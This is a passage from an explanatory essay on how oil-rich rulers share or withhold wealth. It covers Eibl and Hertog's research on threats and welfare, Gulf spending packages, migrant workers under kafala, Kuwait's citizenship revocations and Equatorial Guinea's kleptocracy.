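| | Center-seeking threat | Separatist threat |
|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich countries | Fairer access to health care and schooling; secondary enrollment about 15 points higher | No consistent effect |
| Countries without much oil | No consistent effect | Worse results on most measures |

The gains usually appeared a few years after the threat began, perhaps because fighting disrupts clinics and schools at first. Results for primary enrollment were mixed. Many countries get close to full enrollment whatever their government does, and Eibl and Hertog had fewer cases for this measure.

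Rulers used force as well as welfare. Repression increased after both kinds of threat, in countries with and without oil. In the few oil states with budget records, spending on both subsidies and policing rose after a center-seeking threat, according to the paper's *Supplementary materials*.

### How far to trust the result

The size of the effect is uncertain. Eibl and Hertog also compared changes over time in threatened and unthreatened countries, treating oil income as a matter of degree. One set of estimates implies that secondary enrollment rises by only about 6 points in a country with 8,000 dollars of oil rents per person and no foreign backer, and by about 1 point if the country has a foreign backer. The difference between these two gains is not statistically significant.

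Foreign support therefore doesn't seem to explain the main result, which also held when Eibl and Hertog excluded the threatened governments that relied on an outside power. If anything, a patron may weaken a ruler's incentive to provide welfare by making repression safer. Oman's patron, Britain, was unusual in pressing for schools, but it got little from Said before helping to remove him.

Threats don't arise at random, and neglect may itself cause revolts, as it did in Dhofar. Eibl and Hertog reply that this would make their estimates too low, because a neglectful government would have to overcome a bad trend before any improvement showed up. The expert ratings are another weak point, since the data on threats and the scores for access to health care and schooling come from the same database. An expert who remembers a government as responding to revolutionaries might rate both the threat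 and the access higher. Enrollment figures are better evidence because they come from other sources.

The effect was clear only for leftist movements, which usually demand redistribution. Eibl and Hertog had too few religious and far-right movements to draw a firm conclusion about them. They found no similar effect when they replaced oil with mineral rents or foreign aid, although these sums were much smaller. They also did not test whether oil rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil, so their evidence supports the claim that threats make oil rulers more generous, but not that these rulers would otherwise neglect their people.

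Eibl and Hertog mention Equatorial Guinea only in the puzzle that opens their paper. They give no history of the threats its president faced, so the contrast with Oman illustrates their theory but doesn't confirm it.

### Other explanations for generous rulers

The other Gulf monarchies expanded welfare under similar threats. In 1958 an Arab nationalist rally in Kuwait drew a reported 20,000 school students in a country of barely 200,000 people. In Saudi Arabia, military plots failed in 1955 and 1969. Crown Prince Faisal promised education, health care and political reform in 1962, but later delivered only the education and health care. All of these monarchies faced such threats sooner or later, so the region has no unthreatened oil monarchy to compare them with. Several other things they shared might explain their generosity.

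One explanation is rule by a family that expects to stay in power for generations. This can help, because relatives have a reason to remove a ruler who endangers them all. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Shakhbut was as reluctant to spend oil money as Said. In 1966, after frustrated tribal leaders threatened to mobilize, his brother Zayed replaced him with British support. Zayed, who privately said he feared communist movements, began a rapid development program at once. But Said and Shakhbut belonged to ruling families too, so dynastic rule wasn't enough to make a ruler share the money. It seems to have given families a way to replace a stingy ruler when a threat gave them a reason to do so.

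A small population makes sharing oil money cheaper, which probably explains why Gulf welfare became so lavish. But it can't explain why Oman's welfare is more generous than Equatorial Guinea's, because Equatorial Guinea has fewer people, about 1.9 million to Oman's 5.5 million.

Religion is an even weaker explanation for Oman, where father and son belonged to the same dynasty and the same branch of Islam but made opposite choices. The opposition's ideology may have mattered more than the ruler's. Marxist rebels promised people a share of the oil money, which made it dangerous for a ruler to keep it all.

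Rulers also learned from their neighbors. In 1967 Dubai's Sheikh Rashid approvingly quoted Faisal's saying that "revolution comes from poverty." Better living standards nearby had helped provoke the revolt in Dhofar, so one ruler's generosity could increase the threat to another. To test whether simple copying explained their results, Eibl and Hertog kept only the first case of each kind of threat in each world region. In a separate test, they left out the Middle East and North Africa. Their main findings held in both tests.

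Some rulers may have shared the money because they wanted their countries to develop, and this explanation is the hardest to exclude. Qaboos of Oman complained in private in 1966 that his father was cut off from the people. Five years later, a British diplomat recorded that the new sultan understood how much Oman's stability depended on development. Qaboos may have sincerely wanted development and also feared instability without it. He still kept power for himself, rejecting the constitutional monarchy that his uncle, the prime minister, wanted.

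### The Gulf spending packages of 2011

Gulf rulers turned to mass spending again during the Arab uprisings. On February 23, 2011, twelve days after protesters forced out Egypt's president, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah announced benefits worth 36 billion dollars. A second set of decrees in March brought the total to about 130 billion dollars, or 30 percent of a year's GDP, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) estimated. Like Qaboos, Abdullah spent on both welfare and security. Unemployed Saudis were to get 553 dollars a month, and the king created more than 60,000 law-enforcement jobs.

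Much of the rest went to housing. The government gave its housing loan fund more money and allowed larger loans, as an official explained in the IMF's *Saudi Arabia Addressing Jobs, Housing as Economy Rebounds* (2011). These commitments covered several years, so the headline total overstates what the state spent in 2011.

Governments across the Gulf pledged an extra 157 billion dollars, about 13.4 percent of the region's GDP, according to a bank report cited by Fitch and Pleven (2012). Oman, which also had protests, raised its minimum wage from 364 to 520 dollars a month, according to bpb's *Arab Spring and Labor Markets*. Bahrain's richer neighbors considered giving it more than 10 billion dollars. In *Gulf States Mull Massive Aid to Oman and Bahrain*, Henderson (2011) took the money as a sign that the rulers did not want to make political concessions.

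The Saudi package is a weaker test of the theory than it looks, because oil revenue rose at the same time as the threat of unrest. Unrest helped to push up that revenue, and the IMF's *Saudi Arabia* (2011) forecast a budget surplus of 9.3 percent of GDP even after the new spending. However, unemployment and the housing shortage were long-standing problems that earlier development plans had discussed, so the timing suggests that fear made the king act when he did.

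He also acted before any organized movement came close to threatening the throne. If a ruler spends early enough to prevent such a movement, Eibl and Hertog would code his country as unthreatened, which would make the effect of threats look smaller than it is.

Short bursts of unrest don't always lead to more welfare. Eibl and Hertog cite a 2017 study by Nimah Mazaheri, which found that, in developing countries since 1990, oil was linked to more welfare in years with nonviolent protests and less in years with violent ones.

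### When the threat has passed

The new promises were expensive to keep. The IMF estimated that Saudi Arabia needed an oil price of 80 dollars a barrel to balance its budget in 2011 and would need 98 by 2016. Prices fell far below that from late 2014. Gulf governments then cut subsidies and introduced new taxes. The energy researcher Jim Krane describes these changes as a challenge to the theory of rentier states in Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019). Rulers can evidently withdraw some benefits without losing power.

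Health care and schooling have lasted better in Oman. The leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but infant mortality kept falling, from 102 deaths per 1,000 births in 1978 to 31 in 1990 and about 8 in 2024. The country had 58 hospitals and 1,283 schools by 2008, according to MEED's *Reflecting on 40 years of Sultan Qaboos rule*. The World Bank reports that nearly every infant still received the full course of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2024, but that preschool enrollment fell from 57 percent in 2016 to 27 percent in 2021. The pandemic may account for much of that drop.

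Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare is hard to reverse. Oman's history supports this better than their statistics do, because they count a country as threatened in every year after its first serious threat. Their method can show that services improved over 15 years, but not whether the improvement lasted once the threat ended.

Oman's history also leaves open why a ruler keeps sharing the money. Once a program exists, doctors, teachers and contractors gain an interest in keeping it, as do the citizens who use it or hold public jobs because of it. A ruler may also keep paying because he fears a new revolt if he stops. The protests of 2011 showed that this fear was still reasonable 35 years after the war in Dhofar. Or he may value healthy and educated citizens for their own sake. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need an oil state whose ruler no longer had any revolt to fear. Oil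 money has never made a ruler that secure, but AI might one day.

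## Citizens and migrant workers in the Gulf monarchies

Gulf rulers share their oil money mainly with citizens, while foreigners do most of the work. They build houses, nurse patients and drive taxis, but they can't vote, rarely become citizens and usually have to leave when their jobs end. Rulers treat citizens better even though they hardly need their labor and can't do without the migrants'. This suggests that being useful isn't enough to protect people.

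### Who lives and works in the Gulf

The six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) had about 62.8 million residents in 2025, according to Oman Observer's *Population of GCC countries estimated at 62.8 million in 2025* (2026). The table shows 2024 figures for the four that publish separate figures for citizens and foreigners. They come from *GCC*, a compilation by GLMM, a research program on Gulf migration.

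| Country | Residents | Citizens | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 35.3 million | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Oman | 5.2 million | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| Kuwait | 4.9 million | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| Bahrain | 1.6 million | 46.6% | 53.4% |

Qatar has about 3.1 million residents and the United Arab Emirates 11.3 million. By outside estimates, citizens make up roughly a tenth of the population in each, though neither country publishes a current breakdown by citizenship.

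Citizens make up an even smaller share of workers, since most migrants come as adults to work. Foreigners held nearly 77 percent of jobs across the GCC in 2022, according to Statista's *Share of workers in the Gulf Cooperation Council from 2017 to 2022*. Employment figures in Trends MENA imply about 85 percent for 2025, though the two sources may count workers differently. By rough estimates, citizens are a quarter of the workforce in Saudi Arabia, a fifth in Kuwait (excluding domestic workers) and a twentieth in Qatar.

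### How kafala works

Kafala, the Gulf sponsorship system, ties a migrant's right to live and work in a country to an employer. Several states have loosened the rules, but the traditional system still explains most migrants' complaints.

Most migrants arrive in debt because they pay for their own recruitment. In Human Rights Watch's *Gulf Countries Conflict Hardships Leave Migrants in Limbo* (2026), a Nepali chef in Abu Dhabi says jobs like his cost 300,000 to 400,000 rupees, or about 2,000 to 2,700 dollars. Workers usually borrow the money informally. A worker who borrowed 2,300 dollars at 3 percent a month and repaid 200 dollars a month would need more than 14 months to clear the loan. If his job ended after six months, he would still owe about 1,450 dollars. Recruiters and lenders profit from the debt. Employers also benefit, because they avoid recruitment costs and get workers who can't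 afford to quit.

The employer then becomes the worker's sponsor and arranges the residence permit. Under the traditional rules, the worker needs the sponsor's consent to change jobs, and in some states to leave the country. If a rival firm would pay him 400 dollars a month, his employer can go on paying 300 and keep the difference.

Some sponsors, whether people or companies, don't employ anyone and instead sell their permission to bring in a foreigner. Workers call this a "free visa," and they find their own jobs. A taxi driver in Kuwait told Human Rights Watch that he paid his sponsor 70 dinars, about 226 dollars, every month. A sponsor with ten such drivers would collect about 27,000 dollars a year for little more than letting them stay. Kafala can therefore be a way of sharing rents with citizens, but the money comes from migrants' pay rather than the treasury.

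If a worker leaves his job without permission, his employer can report him for absconding. He can then lose his right to stay, and the police can detain and deport him. Some employers file false reports against workers who ask for unpaid wages. This makes wage theft fairly safe for the employer, because the worker may lose his right to stay before he wins his case, and he has loan payments to make while he waits.

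The government benefits most from deportation. In August 2022 at least 60 migrants protested in Doha, the capital of Qatar, over months of unpaid wages. The authorities arrested some protesters and deported several, while promising to pay the wages. Deported migrants are soon thousands of miles away and their employer can recruit replacements, whereas citizens punished for protesting stay in the country as the ruler's enemies. Kafala also spares the state much of the work of policing foreigners, because sponsors keep track of their own workers.

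### Wages, heat and unexplained deaths

Millions of migrants still come, mainly because the pay is better than at home. Gulf states don't tax wages, and one restaurant worker in Kuwait earned 150 dinars a month, about 485 dollars. In Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026), a Syrian woman in Dubai told the news agency AFP that most people like her had left places that were "just unlivable." Her parents depended on the money she sent. Migrants can be better off in the Gulf than at home and still earn far less than they would if they could bargain freely.

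The work can also be dangerous. *Gulf States* (2026), a Human Rights Watch report on heat, draws on interviews with 20 migrants who worked in construction or delivered goods by motorbike. A road builder in the Emirates described working outdoors at 48 degrees Celsius (118 Fahrenheit). Gulf governments ban outdoor work around midday in summer, but he found the hours before the ban, from about 7:30 to 11:30 a.m., the hardest. Because the ban covers only set hours and dates, it doesn't protect workers on a hot morning or in a hot May. Since 2021 Qatar has also required work to stop whenever an index of heat and humidity passes a set limit, which is closer to what Human Rights Watch wants from every Gulf government.

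Nobody knows how many migrants the heat kills, because doctors often record a young worker's death as "natural causes" or "cardiac arrest" without an autopsy. The family then usually gets no compensation for a work-related death. Pradhan, Kjellstrom and colleagues (*Cardiology*, 2019) compared weather records with the deaths of Nepali workers in Qatar. They estimated that protection from heat could have prevented as many as 200 of 571 cardiovascular deaths between 2009 and 2017. The estimate assumes that heat caused the extra deaths in the hot months, which is plausible because the dead were mostly young men who had passed a medical examination before they arrived.

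The same gap in the records lies behind the dispute over the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, in which three very different figures circulated.

| Deaths | Who they include |
|---|---|
| More than 6,500 | People from five South Asian countries who died in Qatar in 2010–2020, from any cause |
| 414 | Workers of all nationalities whose deaths Qatar classed as work-related, 2014–2020 |
| 40 | Workers on World Cup stadiums, of whom Qatar classed only three as dying from their work |

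Many people repeated the first figure, which the Guardian published in 2021, as the number of workers who died building for the World Cup, but it includes office workers and people who died of ordinary illnesses. The third figure is too narrow because it leaves out the roads, hotels and metro lines that Qatar built in the same years. The second comes closest to answering the question, but it would probably leave out a man who collapsed in his bunk after a shift in the heat. The United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) found that 50 workers died of work-related injuries in Qatar in 2020 alone and that just over 500 suffered severe ones. It also found that the authorities had not properly investigated some deaths of apparently healthy young workers.

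Saudi Arabia will host the World Cup in 2034 and is building on a much larger scale, with less public information. A British television documentary reported in 2024 that 21,000 workers from India, Bangladesh and Nepal had died there since the kingdom launched its development plan, Vision 2030. Like the Guardian's figure, this one has the weakness of counting deaths from every cause. Human Rights Watch published a more telling figure the same year. It found that officials had attributed to natural causes 80 percent of the 884 deaths of Bangladeshis in Saudi Arabia between January and July 2024. In March 2025 a Pakistani foreman, Muhammad Arshad, fell to his death at a stadium site in Al Khobar, the first known death at a stadium being built for the 2034 tournament.

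### Reforms in Qatar and Saudi Arabia

Qatar changed its laws the most. By early 2020 it had stopped requiring exit permits for nearly all workers, and later that year it let migrants change jobs without their employer's consent. A minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about 275 dollars, took effect in March 2021, with extra allowances where the employer doesn't provide food and housing.

These reforms had real effects. The ILO reported that the minimum wage raised the basic pay of about 280,000 people, or 13 percent of the workforce, and that the government approved more than 300,000 job changes in about two years. Qatar helped fund the ILO's program in Doha, so the agency was not fully independent, but employers would have been very unlikely to approve so many job changes under the old rules.

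Qatar did not fully enforce its labour reforms. Employers could still cancel a worker's residence permit or report the worker as missing, and many firms kept asking applicants for a letter from their old employer. The reforms also did little about debts workers took on before they arrived. The food allowance has stayed at 300 riyals a month since 2021. A delivery rider told Human Rights Watch in 2026 that his contract required 12-hour days and at least ten orders a day.

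Saudi Arabia made a smaller change in 2021, letting many private-sector workers change employers after a year and leave the country without the employer's permission. The change excluded domestic workers, who live in their employers' homes and are among the easiest to abuse. A revised labor law followed in February 2025. That October, news outlets around the world overstated the reforms by reporting that the kingdom had abolished kafala. Much of what they described dated from 2021, and most migrants still needed an employer to sponsor their residence. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch still blamed kafala for abuses across the Gulf.

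Qatar went furthest in reforming its treatment of migrant workers while it was preparing for the World Cup and faced a complaint at the International Labour Organization, years of hostile press coverage and pressure from trade unions abroad. With foreigners watching, mistreating workers could now embarrass the government. The migrants were no more useful to Qatar in 2020 than in 2010, when it won the right to host the tournament.

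### Migrants in the war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which began firing missiles and drones at the Gulf states. Human Rights Watch described migrants delivering food and water, nursing patients and keeping infrastructure running under fire. By late August the war had killed 41 people in the Gulf, according to Gulf Times. An advocacy group cited in The Journal's *Iran war has put foreign workers in the Gulf at greater risk* counted at least 24 foreign workers among the dead by May, including eight mariners at sea, and said few migrants had access to bomb shelters. By late October the wider conflict had killed 22 Indian citizens, 14 of them seafarers, according to The New Indian Express' *22 Indians, including 14 seafarers, killed in West Asia conflict, says MEA* (2026). The Indian toll reached 24 after an attack on Riyadh's airport, according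 to *Another Indian dies in Riyadh airport attack as death toll climbs* (Pavithran, 2026).

Early in the war, every civilian the attacks killed in the Emirates was a migrant from Bangladesh, Nepal or Pakistan, according to Middle East Eye's *If I don't work, I go hungry*. This is weaker evidence of unequal protection than it seems, because nine in ten residents are foreign, and six people killed at random would all be foreigners about half the time. But the dead were not a random sample of foreigners. They included a man delivering water, and Arab News' *Migrant workers bear brunt of Iran attacks in Gulf* noted that many held the lowest-paid jobs, which people can't do from home.

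Bahrain's government used its unemployment insurance fund to pay a month's salary to Bahrainis in private jobs. Migrants are three-quarters of the private workforce and had paid into the same fund for years, but they received nothing, as Human Rights Watch's *Bahrain Migrant Workers Harmed by Conflict Get No Aid* (2026) documented. The government excluded them solely because of their nationality. Parliament approved the payments unanimously, and according to media accounts they reached almost 95 percent of eligible workers. Bahrain had done the same during the 2020 pandemic.

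Many migrants lost pay and could not easily leave. Hotels in the Emirates put staff on unpaid leave and told them to buy their own food. One worker paid 240 dinars, about 636 dollars, for a journey home from Bahrain that normally cost 40 dinars. Most stayed because they had debts to repay or families to support.

They also had to be careful about complaining. GCC governments had arrested more than 1,000 people by May for sharing or discussing information about the war, according to Amnesty International. In Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty on wartime repression, migrants described police searching phones at random. The restaurant worker in Kuwait who earned 150 dinars a month had heard of fines of up to 1,000 dinars, almost seven months of his pay, for keeping a video of an attack.

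MEED's *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* (2026) reported a sharp fall in the number of workers leaving the main sending countries for the Gulf. A long shortage might give the remaining migrants more bargaining power, but in the first months of the war demand for their work also fell, at least in hotels, restaurants and taxis.

### Government jobs for citizens

Private employers prefer foreigners to citizens because foreigners cost less and find it hard to leave, so the state hires the citizens itself. In the mid-2010s, the countries with the highest oil and gas income per person had on average more than two citizens in government jobs for each one in private work. In most of the world, private employees outnumber government employees by four or five to one.

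These jobs usually pay more than private ones and are harder to lose. Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy* treats them as a way of buying loyalty. A salary has advantages over a cash grant for this purpose, because the ruler can present it as something the citizen has earned and can take it away from a troublemaker without cutting anyone else's.

Government employment distributes oil money unevenly among citizens. Those who already have government jobs keep them for decades, while younger people and women wait for openings or give up looking. In the four Gulf monarchies with the highest rents, only 36 to 51 percent of citizens were in the labor force. Government jobs also give citizens less reason to learn the skills that private employers want.

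Rulers have tried to protect this bargain even when they needed more revenue. According to IMF calculations cited by Daoud, taxes in the Gulf bring in less than 5 percent of GDP, compared with about 25 percent in advanced economies. Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices for foreigners only. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, presented new taxes as a way to recover money from foreigners and spend it on citizens. Citizens pay value-added tax too, so his account was partly salesmanship, but it shows that he was worried about angering them.

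### Kuwait's withdrawal of citizenship

Citizens are safe only while they keep their citizenship, which Kuwait has taken from tens of thousands of people since March 2024. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites an independent count of 71,059 people, or 4.6 percent of all Kuwaitis, who had lost their citizenship by April 15, 2026. Kuwait revoked the citizenship of another 2,192 people in June (Arab Times' *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals* (2026)), at least 415 in October, reportedly including the billionaire investor Mahmoud Haidar (Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026)), and 33 on December 6 (Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026)). Those lists alone would bring the total to about 73,700.

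In August 2025 the interior minister gave the government's last overall figure for people stripped of citizenship, close to 50,000. The government stopped regularly announcing numbers the next month. Anyone who became Kuwaiti through a person on the lists can lose citizenship too. *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements* (Stockwood, 2026), a report for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, puts the total with dependents at 250,000 to 300,000. Stockwood calls this almost a quarter of all Kuwaitis, but on a base of 1.545 million it is 16 to 19 percent. New Lines Magazine got the same range from an anonymous academic, so the range is much less certain than the count of names on the lists.

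Kuwait's government says it is revoking the citizenship of people who obtained it by fraud or secretly hold a second nationality. Most of the people it has named did neither, according to New Lines Magazine. The largest group is women who became Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men and had to give up their original nationality to do so. An estimated 31,703 of them lost their citizenship in two months, from December 2024 to February 2025. Others had received citizenship for services to the country, among them the singer Nawal al-Kuwaitia and the actor Dawood Hussein. After the war paused the campaign, the government turned mainly to people with a Kuwaiti mother and a foreign father.

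People usually learned from lists of names in the newspaper that Kuwait had revoked their citizenship. They lost access to banks, schools, health care, jobs and pensions until they had valid papers, and the government told them to find another nationality within a year, which most can't do. A decree of April 2026 barred the courts from reviewing nationality decisions (bne IntelliNews, *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules*, 2026). The government later let some foreign-born wives keep their jobs and some benefits, but the interior minister said that this applied only to women with a clean "security file."

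bne IntelliNews suggests that the government wants fewer people to support. That may be part of the reason, but Kuwait has enormous savings, the campaign was well under way before the war cut off its oil exports, and letting the wives keep some benefits reduces what the state saves.

Politics explains more. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali, a senior member of Kuwait's ruling family, wanted parliament's support in a struggle over the succession, so he had large numbers of Bedouin registered as original Kuwaitis, which gave them full political rights. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 percent in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975. Parliament extended full political rights to the children of naturalized citizens in 1994, and Bedouin later became the main part of the parliamentary opposition. The present emir suspended parliament in 2024 and has since taken the vote back from naturalized citizens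 and their descendants, whose political rights had become inconvenient.

The government has also used revocation against individual critics. The interior minister threatened five times to revoke the citizenship of Fawaz al-Kathiri's father if he didn't silence his son, a dissident, according to a source close to the family cited in the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwaiti citizenship revoked from family of political dissident Fawaz Al-Kathiri*. The family then lost its citizenship. This may help to explain why so few Kuwaitis have protested, since a person who objects puts at risk the status of everyone who gets citizenship through him.

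When Iranian missiles began to fall in February 2026, the government paused its weekly announcements of citizenship revocations. Within days of the April ceasefire, it revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people. Officials may have been busy during the war, but a ruler under attack also has good reason not to make new enemies at home.

### Why useful workers had so little power

Migrants are useful to the Gulf as a group, but an employer can replace almost any one of them. If a builder adds 1,000 dollars a month to a firm's income and thousands of others would do the job for 300, his wage will stay near 300. Builders would have to strike together to use their value to the economy as a threat, and debt and deportation make that very hard. Usefulness does protect people who are hard to replace, such as the foreign surgeons and petroleum engineers whom Gulf employers pay well.

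Migrants have also done better when someone outside the country supported them. In February 2018 the Philippines banned its citizens from going to work in Kuwait after an employer there murdered a Filipina maid and hid her body in a freezer. By May, Kuwait had signed an agreement that let Filipino domestic workers keep their passports and phones. The workers were no more useful to Kuwait than they had been before the ban, but their government could now withhold their labor.

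Citizens have kept their benefits without being much needed as workers. They can't be deported, they have relatives in the army and the ministries, and Gulf rulers began sharing the money when movements among citizens looked dangerous. Legal status and the power to threaten a ruler usually go together, so it is hard to say which protects people more. The closest example of people with only legal status is Kuwait's foreign-born wives, who had citizenship but no organization of their own and no court that could overrule the emir. Tens of thousands of them lost their citizenship within months. They kept only what the government chose to give back, and it may have done so because their husbands and children were still Kuwaiti.

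## Equatorial Guinea and Turkmenistan

Equatorial Guinea and Turkmenistan are the closest cases so far to rulers with large rents and no organized mass movement to fear. Both countries have had personalist rule, in which one leader controls appointments, money and force with few institutional limits. Their leaders did fear rivals. Mercenaries set out to overthrow Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea in 2004, and gunmen in boats attacked his palace in 2009. Turkmenistan's first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, said he had survived an assassination attempt in November 2002. But neither man faced an organized mass movement like the Marxist rebels of Dhofar. Eibl and Hertog expect such rulers to reward a small circle and provide little welfare.

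Two countries are too few to show how often rulers neglect or harm people they don't need, and writers tend to choose Equatorial Guinea and Turkmenistan because they turned out badly. Repression may also be the reason no mass movement formed. The two cases are more useful for working out why rulers treat people this way, since different motives should lead to different policies.

| Motive | What we would expect the ruler to do |
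|---|---|
| Indifference | Let services decay without attacking them |
| Theft | Favor spending that his family can take a share of |
| Fear of educated people | Cut schooling more than health care |
| Whim | Adopt policies that bring him neither money nor safety, which a successor soon drops |

### Macías Nguema's terror before the oil

Equatorial Guinea had a murderous government long before it had oil. At independence from Spain in 1968, it had one of the highest incomes per person in sub-Saharan Africa, thanks to cocoa and coffee plantations that relied mainly on Nigerian workers. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, closed the newspapers, outlawed private schools, and banned the word "intellectual" and the collection of statistics. He kept what was left of the state's money in his house. By 1979, when his nephew Obiang overthrew him, about a third of the country's 300,000 people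 had fled, and Macías's government had killed an estimated 20,000 or more, according to Human Rights Watch's *Manna From Heaven* (2017).

Macías had no oil and needed people's work, but this need did not protect them. When the Nigerian workers left in the mid-1970s, he forced citizens onto the plantations and had boats destroyed so that people could not escape.

Obiang's rule is harder to judge because his predecessor, Macías, left the country with almost no electricity, working secondary schools or civil service. Some of its later failures must stem from that. But by 2012, when the economy peaked, Obiang had been in power for 33 years and had received large oil revenues for more than a decade.

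### How oil money reached the ruling family

Companies began pumping oil in Equatorial Guinea in 1991 and found the giant Zafiro field in 1995. GDP rose from $132 million ($330 per person) in 1991 to $19 billion (about $24,300 per person) in 2012. The state took in roughly $25 billion of oil revenue from 2000 to 2008 and another $20 billion from 2009 to 2013.

A US Senate subcommittee traced some of this money in 2004, when it investigated Riggs Bank in Washington. American oil companies paid what they owed the state into a government account there. Withdrawals needed the signatures of Obiang and either a son or a nephew, who both held posts in his government. The investigators found that about $35 million went from this account to two companies whose owners the bank had not identified. The bank had reason to think Obiang owned at least part of one of them. Riggs also accepted nearly $13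 million in cash for accounts belonging to Obiang and his wife, and a bank employee carried some of it in by suitcase.

The family could also profit before any money reached the state. Oil companies rented land and buildings from officials and their relatives, and paid more than $4 million for over 100 students, many of them officials' children, to study abroad. Marathon and ExxonMobil said their dealings were proper and lawful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigates Oil Firms' Deals in West Africa*.

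The best-documented spender is Obiang's eldest son, Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, known as Teodorín. As forestry minister he had an official salary of less than 100,000 dollars a year. In about five years he spent 110 million dollars in the United States and 175 million euros in France, where prosecutors alleged that 110 million euros had come straight from the treasury. He has always said he earned the money in legitimate business. To settle an American case in 2014, he agreed to give up about 30 million dollars, roughly the value of his mansion in Malibu. The US government later spent most of that money on Covid vaccines and medicines for Equatorial Guinea, supplies that his father's government could have afforded many times over.

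In October 2017, a French court convicted Teodorín of laundering embezzled public money. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2021, along with a fine of 30 million euros. He remains vice president, a post his father gave him in 2016, and is his father's likely successor.

### A new capital and unpaid teachers

In 2011 Equatorial Guinea's government spent about 4.6 billion dollars. Infrastructure took 82 percent, while education got 140 million dollars (3 percent) and health 92 million (2 percent). Countries with similar incomes spent an average of about 14 percent on each. To match them, Obiang would have had to move roughly 1.1 billion dollars from infrastructure to education and health, which would still have left about 2.7 billion for infrastructure.

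Part of the explanation is a budget principle that the World Bank calls the "golden rule." Oil revenue was supposed to pay for physical investment, and tax revenue for running costs such as salaries and medicines. The stated purpose was to turn oil into assets that would outlast it. But from 2009 to 2013 taxes and other income brought in only about 400 million dollars a year, compared with 4 billion from oil and gas, so the rule left much more money for building hospitals than for staffing them. In 2008 the state spent 90 million dollars on health, of which less than 18 million went to running costs.

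The rule also suited anyone who wanted to steal. If a road costs 10 million dollars to build, a contractor can bill the state for 15 million and pass part of the extra 5 million to the official who approved it, but it is hard to skim much from a nurse's monthly wage. US investigators alleged that Teodorín told a large construction company to inflate its bills in this way and then received much of the money. According to a leaked American cable, Obiang and his wife partly owned the only company that imported cement. Theft explains this budget better than indifference does, because an indifferent ruler would have no particular reason to prefer buildings to salaries.

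Health spending in Equatorial Guinea mostly helped people close to power. The government put much of the money into two modern hospitals, both called La Paz, which had largely foreign staff and charged fees that ordinary people could not pay. A doctor at the public hospital in Bata, the largest city, told Human Rights Watch that critically ill patients without money simply died.

The evidence on schools is more mixed. In the late 2000s about 40 percent of teachers counted as "volunteers," and parents paid them. The state spent $410 on each primary pupil and $11,435 on each student in higher education, partly through scholarships to study abroad. A ruler who feared educated people would be unlikely to spend so much on higher education, but he might do so to please a few hundred families whose children were likely to reach university. In the first half of 2011 the government spent more on sports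 than on construction for health, education and drinking water combined.

The government did fear students acting together. When oil prices fell, it cut university scholarships by 60 percent in 2015, and students protested peacefully. Police used tear gas and arrested about 100 of them, according to EG Justice, a US-based human rights group. Two ministers reportedly questioned some of the students about which political party was behind the protest.

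The most expensive project was Oyala, a new capital in the jungle about 65 kilometers from Obiang's home town. Its planned cost of 8 billion dollars would have covered health and education spending for 34 years at the 2011 rate. The government already had two sets of ministries, in Malabo and Bata, but Obiang said in 2012 that both cities left him open to a coup because they are on the water. The attack from the sea in 2009 gave him some reason to think so. Because the threat came from a few armed men, it gave him a reason to move his palace but not to build clinics.

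### What happened to health and schooling

Some health outcomes improved. Maternal deaths fell from 1,050 per 100,000 births in 1995 to 342 in 2015, a faster decline than in most of the region. Child mortality also fell, though it stayed far above Oman's. But in 2012, at the height of the boom, 42 percent of primary-school-age children were not in school, and the share of pupils in the right grade for their age had dropped by ten percentage points since 2000.

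Many of the other figures are hard to trust. Reported tuberculosis vaccination fell from 99 percent of infants in 1997 to 35 percent in 2015, but nobody knows how many infants there were. International estimates put the population at 845,000 in 2015, while the government claimed 1.2 million, after claiming 1.6 million three years earlier. If nurses vaccinate 20,000 babies, coverage is 80 percent if there were 25,000 births and 50 percent if there were 40,000. Sources also disagree about water. Human Rights Watch found that more than half of the people had no safe drinking water nearby, the same share as in 1995, while the IMF thought access had improved markedly.

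The most reliable evidence on Equatorial Guinea comes from a 2011 household survey, which did not depend on government records. It found that poor nutrition had stunted the growth of one child in four and that two-thirds of children were anemic. The country's income per person that year was close to that of many industrialized countries.

The lack of statistics may itself result from the government's reliance on oil. A government that taxes its people has to know how many there are and what they earn. Obiang's government could do without that knowledge, and secrecy also protected his family. Human Rights Watch reported that the government released no general budget information until 2015, and that in 2017 police detained the two leaders of the Center for Development Studies and Initiatives, a civic group.

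### The island of Annobón

About 5,000 people live on Annobón, a remote island in Equatorial Guinea. In July 2024 residents wrote to the government to complain that a Moroccan construction company's blasting was damaging their homes and farmland. The authorities arrested dozens of people and cut the island's telephone and internet connections. The Associated Press found that the internet was still off a year later, which made it hard for islanders to use banks or get help in a medical emergency.

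Officials may have mistaken the complaint about dynamite for separatism, because activists had declared Annobón independent in 2022. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers who face separatists to withdraw services from the rebellious region, and the government did this on Annobón, although the islanders had asked only for the blasting to stop. Indifference doesn't explain the response, because an indifferent government would have ignored the letter. Fear of losing the capital doesn't explain it either, because 5,000 people couldn't have seized it.

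### Falling oil output

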